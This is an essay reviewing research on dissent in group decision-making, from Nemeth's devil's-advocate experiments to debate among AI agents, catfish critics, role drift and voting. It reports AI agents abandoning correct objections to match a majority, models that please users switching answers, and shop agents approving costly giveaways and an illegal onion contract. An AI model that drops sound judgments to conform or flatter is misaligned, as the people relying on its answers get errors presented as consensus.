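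Nemeth was most interested in comparing the sincere dissenter with the devil's advocate who believed her own script. In both conditions the dissenter held the same view, the group knew she held it, and she typed the same words. The only difference was that in one condition the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and this removed the benefit. If the result is right, a manager who politely introduces a real objection as devil's advocacy loses much of its value.

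The result also suggests that "sincere" and "assigned" shouldn't be treated as opposites, since a person can be both. The important difference seems to have been whether the group thought the dissenter had chosen to object. One experiment is limited support for such a fine distinction, and finding no differences among the three advocate conditions doesn't prove that they were equal. Still, the sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate, so an oddity in one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

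### Real disagreement among managers

Nemeth's participants read prepared messages, whereas Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, worked with people who already disagreed. They put 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations into 67 groups of three. In some groups, all three members individually favoured the same alternative, and in others, one member favoured a different alternative from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy, so the experiment covered all four combinations of real and assigned dissent.

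Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues looked at whether the groups searched for information one-sidedly. Suppose a group leans towards opening a branch abroad and can choose from ten reports, five for the branch and five against. A group that asks for four favourable reports and one unfavourable report has a bias of three towards its existing view, while a group that asks for two of each has no bias. Members of the first group may read carefully and reason well, yet still become surer of a bad plan, because the reports they chose were unlikely to reveal its faults.

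Groups with real disagreement avoided this bias better than groups with a devil's advocate. That supports Nemeth's ranking, but not the claim that assigned dissent is useless. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), summarising their findings on the same bias, report that devil's advocacy also reduced it, though by less. The bias was stronger in groups with a directive leader, so someone who can't find a sincere dissenter might also reduce it by having the leader say less.

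Schulz-Hardt and colleagues identified confidence as an important step through which dissent affects how much people read the other side. When three people learn that they all agree, they become surer of their conclusion and see less reason to read opposing information. If one member disagrees, the group stays less confident and keeps looking. A devil's advocate would do this less well, presumably because everyone in a group that began unanimous can guess that the person now attacking the plan preferred it a few minutes ago. The attack therefore gives them no reason to doubt that all three agree.

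Related experiments fit this explanation. Very confident groups looked mainly for supporting information, whatever they expected to do next. Moderately confident groups did the same if they expected to have to justify their decision, but if they expected to have to refute counterarguments, they searched evenly or looked mostly for opposing information. An assigned critic might therefore be of some use to a group that is not yet sure of itself, because the members know that objections are coming.

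However, a divided group can search in a balanced way even if its members don't have open minds. Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told people what others thought and varied whether they expected a discussion with those others. People in the minority who expected a discussion searched especially one-sidedly for support for their own view, while those who expected no discussion mostly looked for information against it. So in a divided group, the majority may be collecting evidence for one plan while the dissenter collects evidence for another, and the evidence balances only when they combine it.

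The group still benefits from this, since it sees both sides before it decides. But this differs from the process Nemeth describes, in which the dissenter makes the *others* think more widely. It also weakens the case against assigning someone to dissent. If the group benefits because someone finds the opposing evidence, a person who doesn't believe in it could find it too, as long as they put in the same effort.

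### When a group had both

People often keep putting money into a project because they have already invested in it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) tested whether dissent reduces this tendency in groups. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers used their answers to form groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed. They assigned a devil's advocate in some groups and left the discussion unstructured in others, and each group then made several decisions.

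Escalation fell in the groups that had both a real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate. This is hard to explain if sincere dissent is all a group needs, because divided groups without an advocate should then have done as well. It is equally hard to explain if assigned dissent works without real disagreement, because an advocate should then have helped unanimous groups.

It also seems to conflict with Nemeth's second experiment, in which the role made a sincere objection less effective instead of adding to it. The difference may be that Nemeth gave the role to the dissenter herself. In a divided group of three, the advocate may be someone else, so the real dissenter still speaks without an assigned role while a second person keeps the question open. Repetition may matter too. Someone who has lost the argument about the first decision might let the next one pass, but a devil's advocate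 has to object every time. Both explanations are guesses, and the experiment doesn't show which is right.

Greitemeyer and colleagues also discuss whether the groups that pulled back acted rationally. Spending more on a losing course is sometimes justified, for instance when most of the cost has already been paid and the return is still to come, so a group that escalates less hasn't necessarily made a better decision.

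### Better thinking or better decisions?

The same reservation applies to most of the evidence for sincere dissent. A personal injury case has no correct award, so Nemeth could show that people thought about both sides but not that they reached a fairer figure. Finding more solutions to a management problem is useful only if somebody then picks a good one. Balanced reading helps a group that is wrong, but it may only take up time if the group is already right.

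The evidence for assigned dissent is better on whether dissent improves judgment. In Waddell and colleagues' study, a devil's advocate helped groups working on a murder mystery that had a right answer. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 summary by Schwenk in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) reports that real disagreement can also help groups find a correct answer, but that finding comes from comparing divided groups with united ones, not sincere critics with assigned ones.

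The murder mystery result is hard to reconcile with Nemeth's finding that no kind of devil's advocate helped. One reason may be that Nemeth's advocates couldn't respond to anyone. They worked from a script because a fair comparison required them to use the same words as the sincere dissenter. Waddell and colleagues' advocates were live members of the group and could follow up on what the others said. Nemeth's design isolates the effect of the role on the listeners, but it removes most of what a good devil's advocate does.

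Nemeth doesn't reject every kind of deliberate opposition. She told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that decides which stock to buy and then requires a memo explaining why the decision is wrong. Someone spends several days writing the memo and has to defend it under questioning. Nemeth calls this "a clone of authentic dissent" and says it is about as close as a procedure can get. Yet everyone knows that the firm assigned the task. The memo takes more work than ordinary devil's advocacy, and perhaps it also affects different people, since Nemeth stresses how it helps the writer's own thinking. Simko's dialectical exchange, in which people argued for a plan they hadn't written, may have helped in the same way.

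This concession makes her position seem less absolute than the claim that only sincere dissent works. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, still hold that dissent should be authentic to stimulate divergent thinking, and that it does so even when the others don't value the dissenter. But they describe role-playing as less effective, which is easier to defend than saying it has no effect. Given the findings on information search, "less effective" is probably the right description.

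The difference matters because nobody can order a colleague to disagree sincerely. An organisation has to choose people who already see things differently, and Nemeth thinks it usually doesn't. Her example is a president's cabinet, whose members may differ in sex and ethnicity but got their posts through loyalty and a shared ideology. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues got round this by asking people for their views separately and then putting people who disagreed with each other in the same group, which works only if somebody disagrees to begin with.

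### Sincere, or only believed to be

In both of Nemeth's experiments, the "authentic" dissenter was staged. In the injury case, B's opinion was a set of prepared messages, and in the management problem the dissenter was an accomplice typing from a script. Participants thought someone in the conversation held the dissenting view and had decided to speak up for it, but nobody had.

In Nemeth's experiments, the supposedly sincere dissenter was playing a role without the listeners knowing it. The experiments therefore show that people think more widely when they believe a dissenter is sincere, but they can't show that sincerity itself has this effect. The design was reasonable, because a real dissenter would have used different words each time, and Nemeth could not have separated the effect of the words from that of the conviction.

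The philosopher Agnes Callard says she once played devil's advocate in a class without announcing it. She argued that devil's advocacy destroys the trust that conversation depends on, since there is no reason to take someone seriously who doesn't believe what they are saying. The others found this so convincing that they banned devil's advocates for the rest of the year. She would presumably have had a harder time convincing them if they had known she was playing devil's advocate.

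In ordinary life, a dissenter's sincerity and other people's belief in it are hard to separate for long. A person who means an objection has usually thought about it, can answer a reply, and comes back to it after others have moved on, while an actor with no opinion tends to run out of things to say. This could partly explain the results on real disagreement among managers, because the dissenters there chose their own words. Conviction might matter in live groups by improving what the dissenter says, an effect Nemeth's experiments could not detect because their scripts were fixed.

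If members of a group find out that it uses secret role-players, they have a reason to discount the next objection, including a sincere one. This risk wouldn't show up in a single experiment.

### What this predicts for language models

A language model that reads a person's objection is in a similar position to Nemeth's participants behind their partitions. It has only the text, so a person's sincerity can affect it only through the words of the message, including any words about who is speaking and why. The possible explanations for Nemeth's results then lead to different predictions:

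| If dissent works through... | Same objection, presented as sincere or as assigned | A live exchange with no mention of roles |
|---|---|---|
| the listener's belief about the speaker | The "sincere" version does more | A believer and a convincing actor do equally well |
| the speaker's conviction, which improves what they say | No difference | The believer does better |
| new facts and arguments alone | No difference | Whoever brings better material does better |

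If dissent works because the listener believes it is sincere, then how a supervisor introduces an objection matters. Agents that read "I've been asked to play devil's advocate" would mostly defend their answer, while the same objection without that preface would make them reconsider, even if the supervisor didn't believe it. A model might react this way because it learned from human writing, in which people take role-players less seriously. But it might instead ignore the preface.

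If conviction matters because it improves what people say, the preface would make little difference, but a script would be a poor substitute for a person who has read the agents' work and thinks it is wrong. The agents will usually have a fluent answer to the first objection. Someone who understands the problem can explain why that answer fails, but the supervisor can't write that explanation into a script beforehand. If only new facts or arguments count, the supervisor's opinion is irrelevant, and even a sincere objection will achieve nothing unless it contains one the agents lack.

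The findings on confidence also suggest that an objection should first make the agents less confident, and that the agents whose confidence falls most should then look up the most evidence against their own answer. This depends on whether the confidence a model reports is related to what it does next. If it isn't, an objection might make the agents sound more modest without making their search any less one-sided.

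Nemeth's boldest claim, that dissent helps even when it is wrong, may be the hardest to apply to AI agents. It depends on listeners who can take an objection seriously without giving in to it. A model that has learned to please its user may instead treat a person's objection as a correction and change its answer at once. A mistaken objection would then lead the model to replace one unexamined answer with another, and might do so faster if it sounded more sincere. To test this, researchers would have to give agents objections known to be wrong and record whether the agents consider more possibilities or just switch answers.

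## The case for letting AI agents supply the dissent

The experiments on devil's advocacy showed that a person who objects to a group's plan risks friction with colleagues. An AI agent instructed to object has no colleagues to offend, and it can read every message the other agents exchange and answer within seconds, at any hour.

The best part of the argument is that a dissenting agent can take part in every round. Errors in Pitre and colleagues' debates peaked when agents first read one another's answers. A human supervisor would have to be watching at that moment to interrupt, and most supervisors see the agents' work only after the agents have agreed. A dissenting agent may not need much insight, since changing one member's instructions was enough to help the groups solving a murder mystery. And because each objection takes only some computing time, it doesn't matter much if most objections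 don't help.

On this view, people should design the dissent and then leave the agents to it.

### How to make agents disagree

The most direct method is to give one agent the job of critic. Its instructions might read:

> Before the group settles on an answer, name the weakest step in its reasoning and one fact that would show that the answer is wrong. If you find no serious fault, report that instead.

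The last sentence is there because a critic that has to object every time will invent faults, and the other agents then have to work out which objections are real.

Another method leaves the group as it is and changes what each agent needs before it gives up its answer:

> Keep your answer unless another agent gives a fact, calculation or source you had not considered. If you change your answer, state what persuaded you. The number of agents who disagree with you is not a reason to change your answer.

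This protects existing disagreement and may also discourage withholding, in which an agent states the majority's answer while giving a different one in private. It does not help a group whose members all started with the same mistake.

Developers can also build the team from different models, for example one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and send them all the same request:

> Answer the question on your own first. Then read the other two answers and point out any step you think is wrong.

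When a team mixes models from different companies, their disagreement comes from differences in training, so it is the closest AI agents come to authentic dissent. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, notes that in some studies the mix of models produced most of the improvement. A mixed team can still fail if one model is much weaker than the others, if one adopts its partner's manner, as Ko and Geiping observed, or if the models make mistakes on the same questions.

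Researchers tried early versions of these methods in 2023 and 2024. Tillmann lists systems with critics, verifiers and "red team" agents, and one whose designers told the agents to "hold divergent views". In *DEBATE* (2024), several agents graded machine-written text while one of them criticised the others' arguments. The system did better than earlier automatic graders on two standard tests. These projects showed that a model would act as a critic when asked, but grading text is very different from making decisions as a group.

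### The catfish agent

In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a dissenting agent for medical questions. They named it after the catfish supposedly put in tanks of sardines to keep them moving and therefore alive. The agent was meant to prevent "silent agreement", in which agents produce a final answer without meaningful discussion or checking. In two existing systems of medical agents, this happened on at least 61% of the hard questions they examined.

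Their system begins with a moderator agent that sorts each question by difficulty:

- **Basic questions:** The moderator answers alone. The catfish agent then reviews the reasoning, and the moderator can revise its answer.
- **Intermediate questions:** The moderator recruits several specialist agents, which write their first diagnoses separately and then discuss them in rounds. The catfish agent looks for weak reasoning or diagnoses that nobody has considered, and objects when it finds them. The discussion ends if two objections in a row fail to produce any real disagreement, or when it reaches a limit on rounds.
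- **Advanced questions:** Several teams work in turn, each improving on the previous team's report. The catfish agent moves between teams, chooses its own medical specialty and raises challenges that the team members have to answer.

In one basic case, a woman 28 weeks pregnant had chest pain and shortness of breath. The moderator suspected a blood clot in the lung and chose a CT scan, mentioning the risk of radiation in pregnancy only in passing. The catfish agent argued that the moderator should weigh the possible harm to the fetus against the scan's diagnostic value, and suggested a different kind of scan with a lower dose. In response, the moderator gave the radiation risk more weight and switched to the other scan, the answer the benchmark counted as correct.

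Wang and colleagues tested the system on the hardest questions from nine medical question sets. With OpenAI's o3-mini running every agent, the system answered about 45% correctly on average. The same model answering alone scored 28%, and the best rival model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 32.5%. On three sets of questions about medical images, the system running GPT-4o scored about 5 points higher on average than the better of the two existing agent systems.

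These comparisons flatter the catfish, because a team of agents does far more computing than one model answering once. The best test of the dissent itself is therefore one in which Wang and colleagues took the catfish agent out of their own system. They used GPT-4o and the hard questions from one set, MedQA:

| Where the catfish agent took part | Correct answers | Silent agreement on intermediate questions |
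|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| With the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| In the specialist team only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| In both places | 50% | 6 of 35 |

The improvement is large, and it grows as the catfish agent takes part in more of the work. But the set has only about 100 questions, so a gain of 14 points is near the limit of what chance could produce. Five of those points depended on letting the agent adjust how strongly it objected. The moderator also did not sort the questions the same way each time, which changed the number of intermediate questions between versions, so the versions differed in more than how they used the catfish agent.

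What the agents discuss also matters. Without the catfish, they discussed 13 of the intermediate questions and got five right, hardly better than their overall score. With the catfish in both places, they discussed 29 and got 16 right. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that getting agents to talk is not enough and that a specific objection gives them something useful to discuss.

Other methods achieved part of the improvement without a dissenter. AFlow, which automatically searches for a good sequence of prompts, scored 48% on the same MedQA questions. Averaged over all nine sets with GPT-4o, the catfish system beat AFlow by about four points, largely because of one set. That margin is a more realistic estimate of its advantage over a strong alternative than the comparison with a single model.

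The catfish can also be right to object and still be overruled. When the agents had to identify which benefit of saunas an article did not support, the catfish challenged the moderator's answer and proposed another, but the moderator kept its first answer, which was wrong. Dissent that is easy to produce is of little use if the agent making the decision can dismiss it without checking.

### AI devil's advocates in human groups

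Experiments have also used language models as devil's advocates among people. They show whether a model's objections can improve someone's decision, but not how AI agents respond to dissent.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had 350 people in 120 groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction and then saw one from a computer program, RiskComp, before the group discussed the case. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately trained RiskComp on biased data so that it would be less accurate for Black defendants with few earlier offences. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the rest.

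Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four versions, all run on GPT-3.5. Each argued against either the group's majority or RiskComp, and either posted three criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The versions that took part throughout classified each message as it arrived and replied only when someone gave a reason for the position they had to oppose, questioning that reason in a sentence or two.

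Only the version that argued with RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups more accurate. The gain was about a seventh of a standard deviation and barely passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.047). With four versions to compare, one such result could easily be luck. The gain also came mainly from cases involving the kinds of defendants RiskComp was trained on, so the advocate helped least where groups most needed to distrust the program's advice. The version that posted its criticisms of RiskComp only at the start may have made groups slightly more willing to follow the program when it was right, but that result was even weaker.

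Opposing the majority, as a devil's advocate traditionally does, made no clear difference. This may be because the groups' errors came partly from trusting RiskComp, and an advocate that opposed the majority sometimes ended up defending RiskComp. If so, a critic among AI agents might do better to challenge the source of a shared answer, such as a document all the agents have read, than to oppose the majority.

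The advocate appeared in the chat as a red skull, so nobody could have mistaken it for a colleague who sincerely disagreed. If the gain was real, it counts against the strongest version of Nemeth's claim, that dissent from someone playing a part does no good. But people did not enjoy it, and the groups that made the most accurate decisions rated their own performance and teamwork lowest.

A newer experiment had a larger effect. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. The task was a hidden profile, like the murder mystery, and each person's facts pointed to a different candidate. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat. After each message, it scored each of three possible contributions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member and a devil's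 advocate message. It sent the highest-scoring one if the score was above 70.

The model had neither the candidates' ratings nor the correct answer. Even so, 52 of the 92 groups it helped (56.5%) chose the best candidate, compared with 15 of the 46 groups without it (32.6%). It did equally well whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. This supports the case for AI dissent, because it means that a critic can improve a decision without knowing the answer.

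The result is hard to credit to dissent for two reasons. Córdova and colleagues did not test the devil's advocate messages separately from the summaries and nudges, and they counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Although the AI help was designed partly to interrupt early agreement, groups that had it were far more likely to vote unanimously, and their members sent roughly 60% more messages of agreement. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading a last holdout in groups where two people already had the right answer. Groups that received messages together also revealed more private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7, so sharing more information probably helped them too.

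A model might also help by dissenting alongside a person who disagrees with more powerful colleagues. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one, and the seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a model posted its own counterarguments every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own ideas.

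The model's own counterarguments made juniors 1.2 points more satisfied with the decision, on a seven-point scale, and less likely to feel marginalised. One junior said the AI's dissent meant "I wasn't the only one who stood out". An earlier report from the same research, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), quotes one junior who felt much the same way and another who doubted that the AI was worth the effort if the outcome didn't change.

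The private channel, which was meant to protect juniors, lowered their sense of safety in speaking up by 1.4 points. They had expected the AI to get their ideas a better hearing, but then watched the seniors ignore those ideas. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior told the researchers. Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the interviews make this explanation believable.

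The seniors got their way in about 80% of the decisions. The counterarguments made dissent feel better but had little effect on the outcome, and since neither choice was objectively right, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the seniors should have listened. AI agents might discount an AI critic less than these people did, because the other members of their group are also AIs. But they could still dismiss it for other reasons, as the moderator did with the catfish.

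### When an advocate leaves its role

The case for AI dissent assumes that a model told to disagree will keep disagreeing. Dietrich (2026) tested this in *When Roles Fail* on TRUST, a system that evaluates political statements. TRUST gives each statement to three advocates. The critical one looks for reasons to reject it, the balanced one takes no side, and the charitable one looks for what is reasonable in it. Each advocate runs on a different model and receives a fact-checking report.

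Dietrich used 30 statements in English, such as "Rent control policies reduce housing affordability for new tenants in the long run". Each advocate evaluated every statement five times, which gave 450 texts. Another model, Mistral Large, then read each text and judged which role it fitted:

| Assigned role | Model | Texts that fitted the role |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 120 of 150 (80%) |
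| Balanced | GPT-5.2 | 133 of 150 (89%) |
| Charitable | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 of 150 (10%) |

To measure the direction of the failures, Dietrich scored a critical text as −1, a balanced one as 0 and a charitable one as +1, and averaged the difference between the role a text fitted and the role its author had:

drift = (1/N) × Σ (score of the text − score of the assigned role)

The critical advocate's drift was +0.24, a slight lean towards leniency. The charitable advocate drifted further, towards criticism, scoring −1.36 out of a possible −2. It wrote 69 texts that fitted the critical role and 66 that fitted the balanced one, and it attacked the statements it was supposed to defend more than four times as often as it defended them.

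Models seem much better at attacking than at defending, which looks encouraging for anyone who wants a critic. But part of the gap comes from the instructions, which told the advocates that the fact-check always took precedence. A fact-check that lists contradictions and missing context gives a critic plenty to use, while the charitable advocate may have deferred to it at the expense of the instruction to be charitable.

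The advocates also rated how well the facts supported each statement, from −2 to +2, and they tended to drop their assigned role when the rating didn't support it. With a revised prompt that asked it to look for a valid core even in a false statement, Claude was charitable every time it rated the facts at +1 or above, about half the time at 0 and never at −1. In a separate test of the critical role, Gemini was critical in all 22 runs that it rated −2, in 78% of those it rated −1 and in none of the 56 it rated 0 or higher.

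Dietrich also sees an asymmetry at −1, where the charitable role failed completely while the critical role mostly survived. But a rating of −1 means that the facts count against the statement, which favours the critic. The matching case for the critic is +1, where the critical role failed completely too. Both advocates kept to their roles when their ratings favoured their side and gave them up when the ratings went against it. Each model produced its rating and argument together, so the link between them is partly built in, but the results still show that an instruction to criticise does not reliably make a model argue against a statement it rates as supported by the facts.

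In some ways that is useful, because an agent that attacks true statements on command would waste everyone's time. But a group most needs a critic when its wrong answer looks right, and a critic that finds the answer as convincing as the others do will drop its objection and may even agree. On the rent control statement, which has support from mainstream economists, the critical advocate ended up defending it in two of five runs.

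### Seymour Cash as a supervisor

Something similar happened in Anthropic's lunchroom shop. The company had brought in Seymour Cash partly to stop Claudius from giving away stock and discounts to anyone who asked. Cash announced strict rules, including a minimum profit margin of 50%, and required Claudius to get approval for every financial decision.

Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund or store credit gives up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it. Some of the approved requests may have been sensible, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that Cash supervised badly. The refunds are stronger evidence, because they show that Cash enforced a rule against one kind of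 generosity while permitting a more expensive kind. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash's management.

Claudius also gained nothing from Cash's second opinion when an engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions. The two agents were copies of the same model, and neither saw a problem. Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Then another member of staff told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the deal.

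### Would a better prompt or a different model fix it?

Defenders of AI dissent can reply that these dissenters were badly designed. Cash was a manager with sales targets, and its main task was to make the shop succeed, not to look for mistakes. The catfish agent's task was to look for mistakes, and it helped even though it ran on the same model as the specialists. Copies of one model can therefore disagree usefully when their instructions differ. If a model doesn't keep to its role, a developer can rewrite the prompt or choose another model.

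Dietrich's results support this up to a point. With the revised prompt, the share of Claude's texts that were charitable rose from 10% to 39%, and Mistral Large reached 67% with the same prompt. Mistral also stayed charitable in 31% of the runs in which it rated the facts at −1, whereas Claude never did at that rating. When Claude left the role, it switched to criticism about 60% of the time, while Mistral usually retreated to a neutral position. A similar difference would be important for a critic among AI agents, because changing sides would add another voice to the consensus instead of leaving the group where it was, as going neutral would.

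The comparison probably favours Mistral somewhat, because Mistral judged which role each text fitted, including the texts it had written itself. Dietrich had picked it as the judge because it was not one of the three original advocates. The improvement also depended on the rest of the system. On a set of German statements, replacing one fact-checking service with another cut Claude's rate from 48% to 33%, while Mistral's hardly changed. A developer who gets an advocate to stay in role would have to test it again after changing anything it reads.

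A larger gap in the evidence is that both repairs were to the charitable role. Dietrich did not try a better prompt or a different model for the critic, whose failures matter more for stopping runaway agreement. The charitable role is still relevant, because agents can reject a good idea too quickly as well as accept a bad one, and someone then has to defend the good idea. But these figures don't show how well a new prompt would keep a critic objecting to an answer it finds convincing.

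Anthropic says better instructions reduced both Claudius's unwise discounts and the overnight conversations in the shop. But one of the changes that helped most was a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic, and no other agent had to disagree with it to get that result.

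## The case for independent answers and outside checks instead of dissent

Claudius quoted more realistic prices once it had to look them up, without anyone having to argue with it. People who distrust dissent as a remedy would generalise from cases like this. They think objections come too late, after the agents have read one another's answers and started to agree. They would instead have the agents vote before any discussion and then check the result against something outside the group.

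### Why independent votes help

The argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that he considered a group choosing between two options by majority vote, like a jury deciding between guilty and innocent. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and members make mistakes independently, then adding members makes the majority more reliable, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

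Suppose three agents answer independently, and each is correct 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five agents the figure is 83.7%, and with nine it is 90.1%. But if the other agents copy the first, the group is right 70% of the time, however many of them vote. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent agents is right 35% of the time.

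Agents that have never communicated can still make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a label as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

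effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. With r at 0.39, nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, but a majority of equally accurate independent voters would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Some answers counted as errors may have been reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about.

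Asking the same model again adds almost no independence. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), the median correlation between repeated runs of one model was 1.00. Using models from different companies, as in the previous section's mixed teams, may also help less than assumed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Agents therefore start with limited independence, and discussion may remove much of it.

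### How much of debate's benefit comes from voting

Most debates among AI agents end in a vote, so a group that outperforms a single agent may owe this to the vote and not the debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by having five copies of a model answer questions from seven standard tests, which included arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. They counted the votes before any discussion and again after several rounds of it. These are the average scores for two small models, using whichever form of debate worked best for each:

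| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five agents without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.5% |

Debate did slightly better than voting on a few of the tests, including the one on medicine with Qwen agents. When Choi and colleagues tried a larger Qwen model on two tests, voting and the best debates scored almost the same.

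They explain the results with a model of how agents influence one another. Suppose an agent's belief consists of six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It reads five answers from agents with the same belief and adds one count for each. On average, three of the five are right, which makes nine counts out of fifteen, still 60%. The agent's belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In a single debate, though, all five answers might be wrong by chance. The agent's belief in the right answer then drops to 40%, and it is more likely to pass on a wrong answer in the next round. Beliefs can therefore drift a long way in individual debates, but the drifts cancel out over many debates.

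This model describes runaway agreement well, but it assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them, so it can't show that good reasons never help. It also doesn't explain the worst results. On arithmetic, five Qwen agents scored 99% by voting but 67% after three rounds of one kind of debate, below the 81% that a single agent scored.

Choi and colleagues then changed the rules so that an agent kept its answer once it got the question right. In five-round debates, this raised the Qwen agents' average score from about 71% to 83%. The method needs an answer key, so it is only a demonstration, but it suggests how much a reliable outside check could add. They also tried a version without the key, in which agents favoured the majority's answer. This raised the average to about 76%, still no better than voting at the start.

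Debate also uses more computing than a single vote. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) gave both methods the same budget, comparing three rounds of debate among three agents with a vote among nine independent answers from the same model, and debate's advantage disappeared. Debate did still correct wrong first-round majorities, 64% of them in teams of different models and 43% in teams of identical ones.

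In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions from international opinion surveys that have no right answer. The models were instructed to be friendly, neutral or hostile. At least 70% of replies expressed strong agreement under friendly instructions, compared with fewer than 20% under hostile ones. Yet at the end of the discussions, the models still held their original answer in 92 to 97% of comparisons.

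Qian also secretly told one model in a pair to oppose its partner. The partner changed its answer in 7.7% of these cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates. This weakens the case for assigning an AI critic to stop false consensus, since the critic made the transcript more argumentative but barely changed the answers. But the models were debating opinion questions, where a critic has no mistake to find, unlike the medical questions on which the catfish agent helped.

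### What one round of debate did to seven judges

A group of seven models can become unanimous even when most of them keep their answers, because a single change may remove the last dissent. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, tracked this from round to round as seven models from seven providers judged whether 600 programs were correct. Other models had written the programs, and Shu ran a full set of tests on each to find out which ones worked, but the judges never saw the results. They first gave their verdicts alone in a blind round. In each of three debate rounds, each judge saw the other six judges' latest verdicts, with a short excerpt of the reasoning behind each, and then judged again.

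Shu also ran a fifth of the tests separately, as an outside check that could miss some bugs. The check counted as one vote, and its pass or fail replaced the verdict of each judge in turn. There were 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, which gave 291 × 7 = 2,037 replacements per round:

| Round | Unanimous | Split 4–3 | Verdicts changed | Majority correct | Decisions the check corrected |
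|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 programs | – | 91.8% | 8 of 2,037 |
| Debate 1 | 95.2% | 2 programs | 11.8% | 92.4% | 0 |
| Debate 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% | 0 |
| Debate 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% | 0 |

Replacing one vote can change the decision only when the panel is split 4–3, because a 5–2 majority would still win 4–3. The eight corrections came from only two programs, each corrected four times, once for each majority judge the check replaced. So the check achieved little even before the debate, and the first debate round removed nearly all the close votes it could have changed.

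The loss of visible disagreement matters more than the eight corrections. In the blind round, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge disagreed on 16 of them. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong about 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. A person who checked every split vote would have found two thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

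In the first debate round, 96% of the judges' verdict changes were towards the majority they had just seen. One judge had found a real bug but withdrew its objection, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

To find out whether the judges had persuaded one another, Shu repeated the first debate round with different information. For 280 programs with usable verdicts in every version, the results were:

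| What the judges had before judging again | Unanimous |
|---|---|
| Blind round, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| Only a request to take a second look | 83.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

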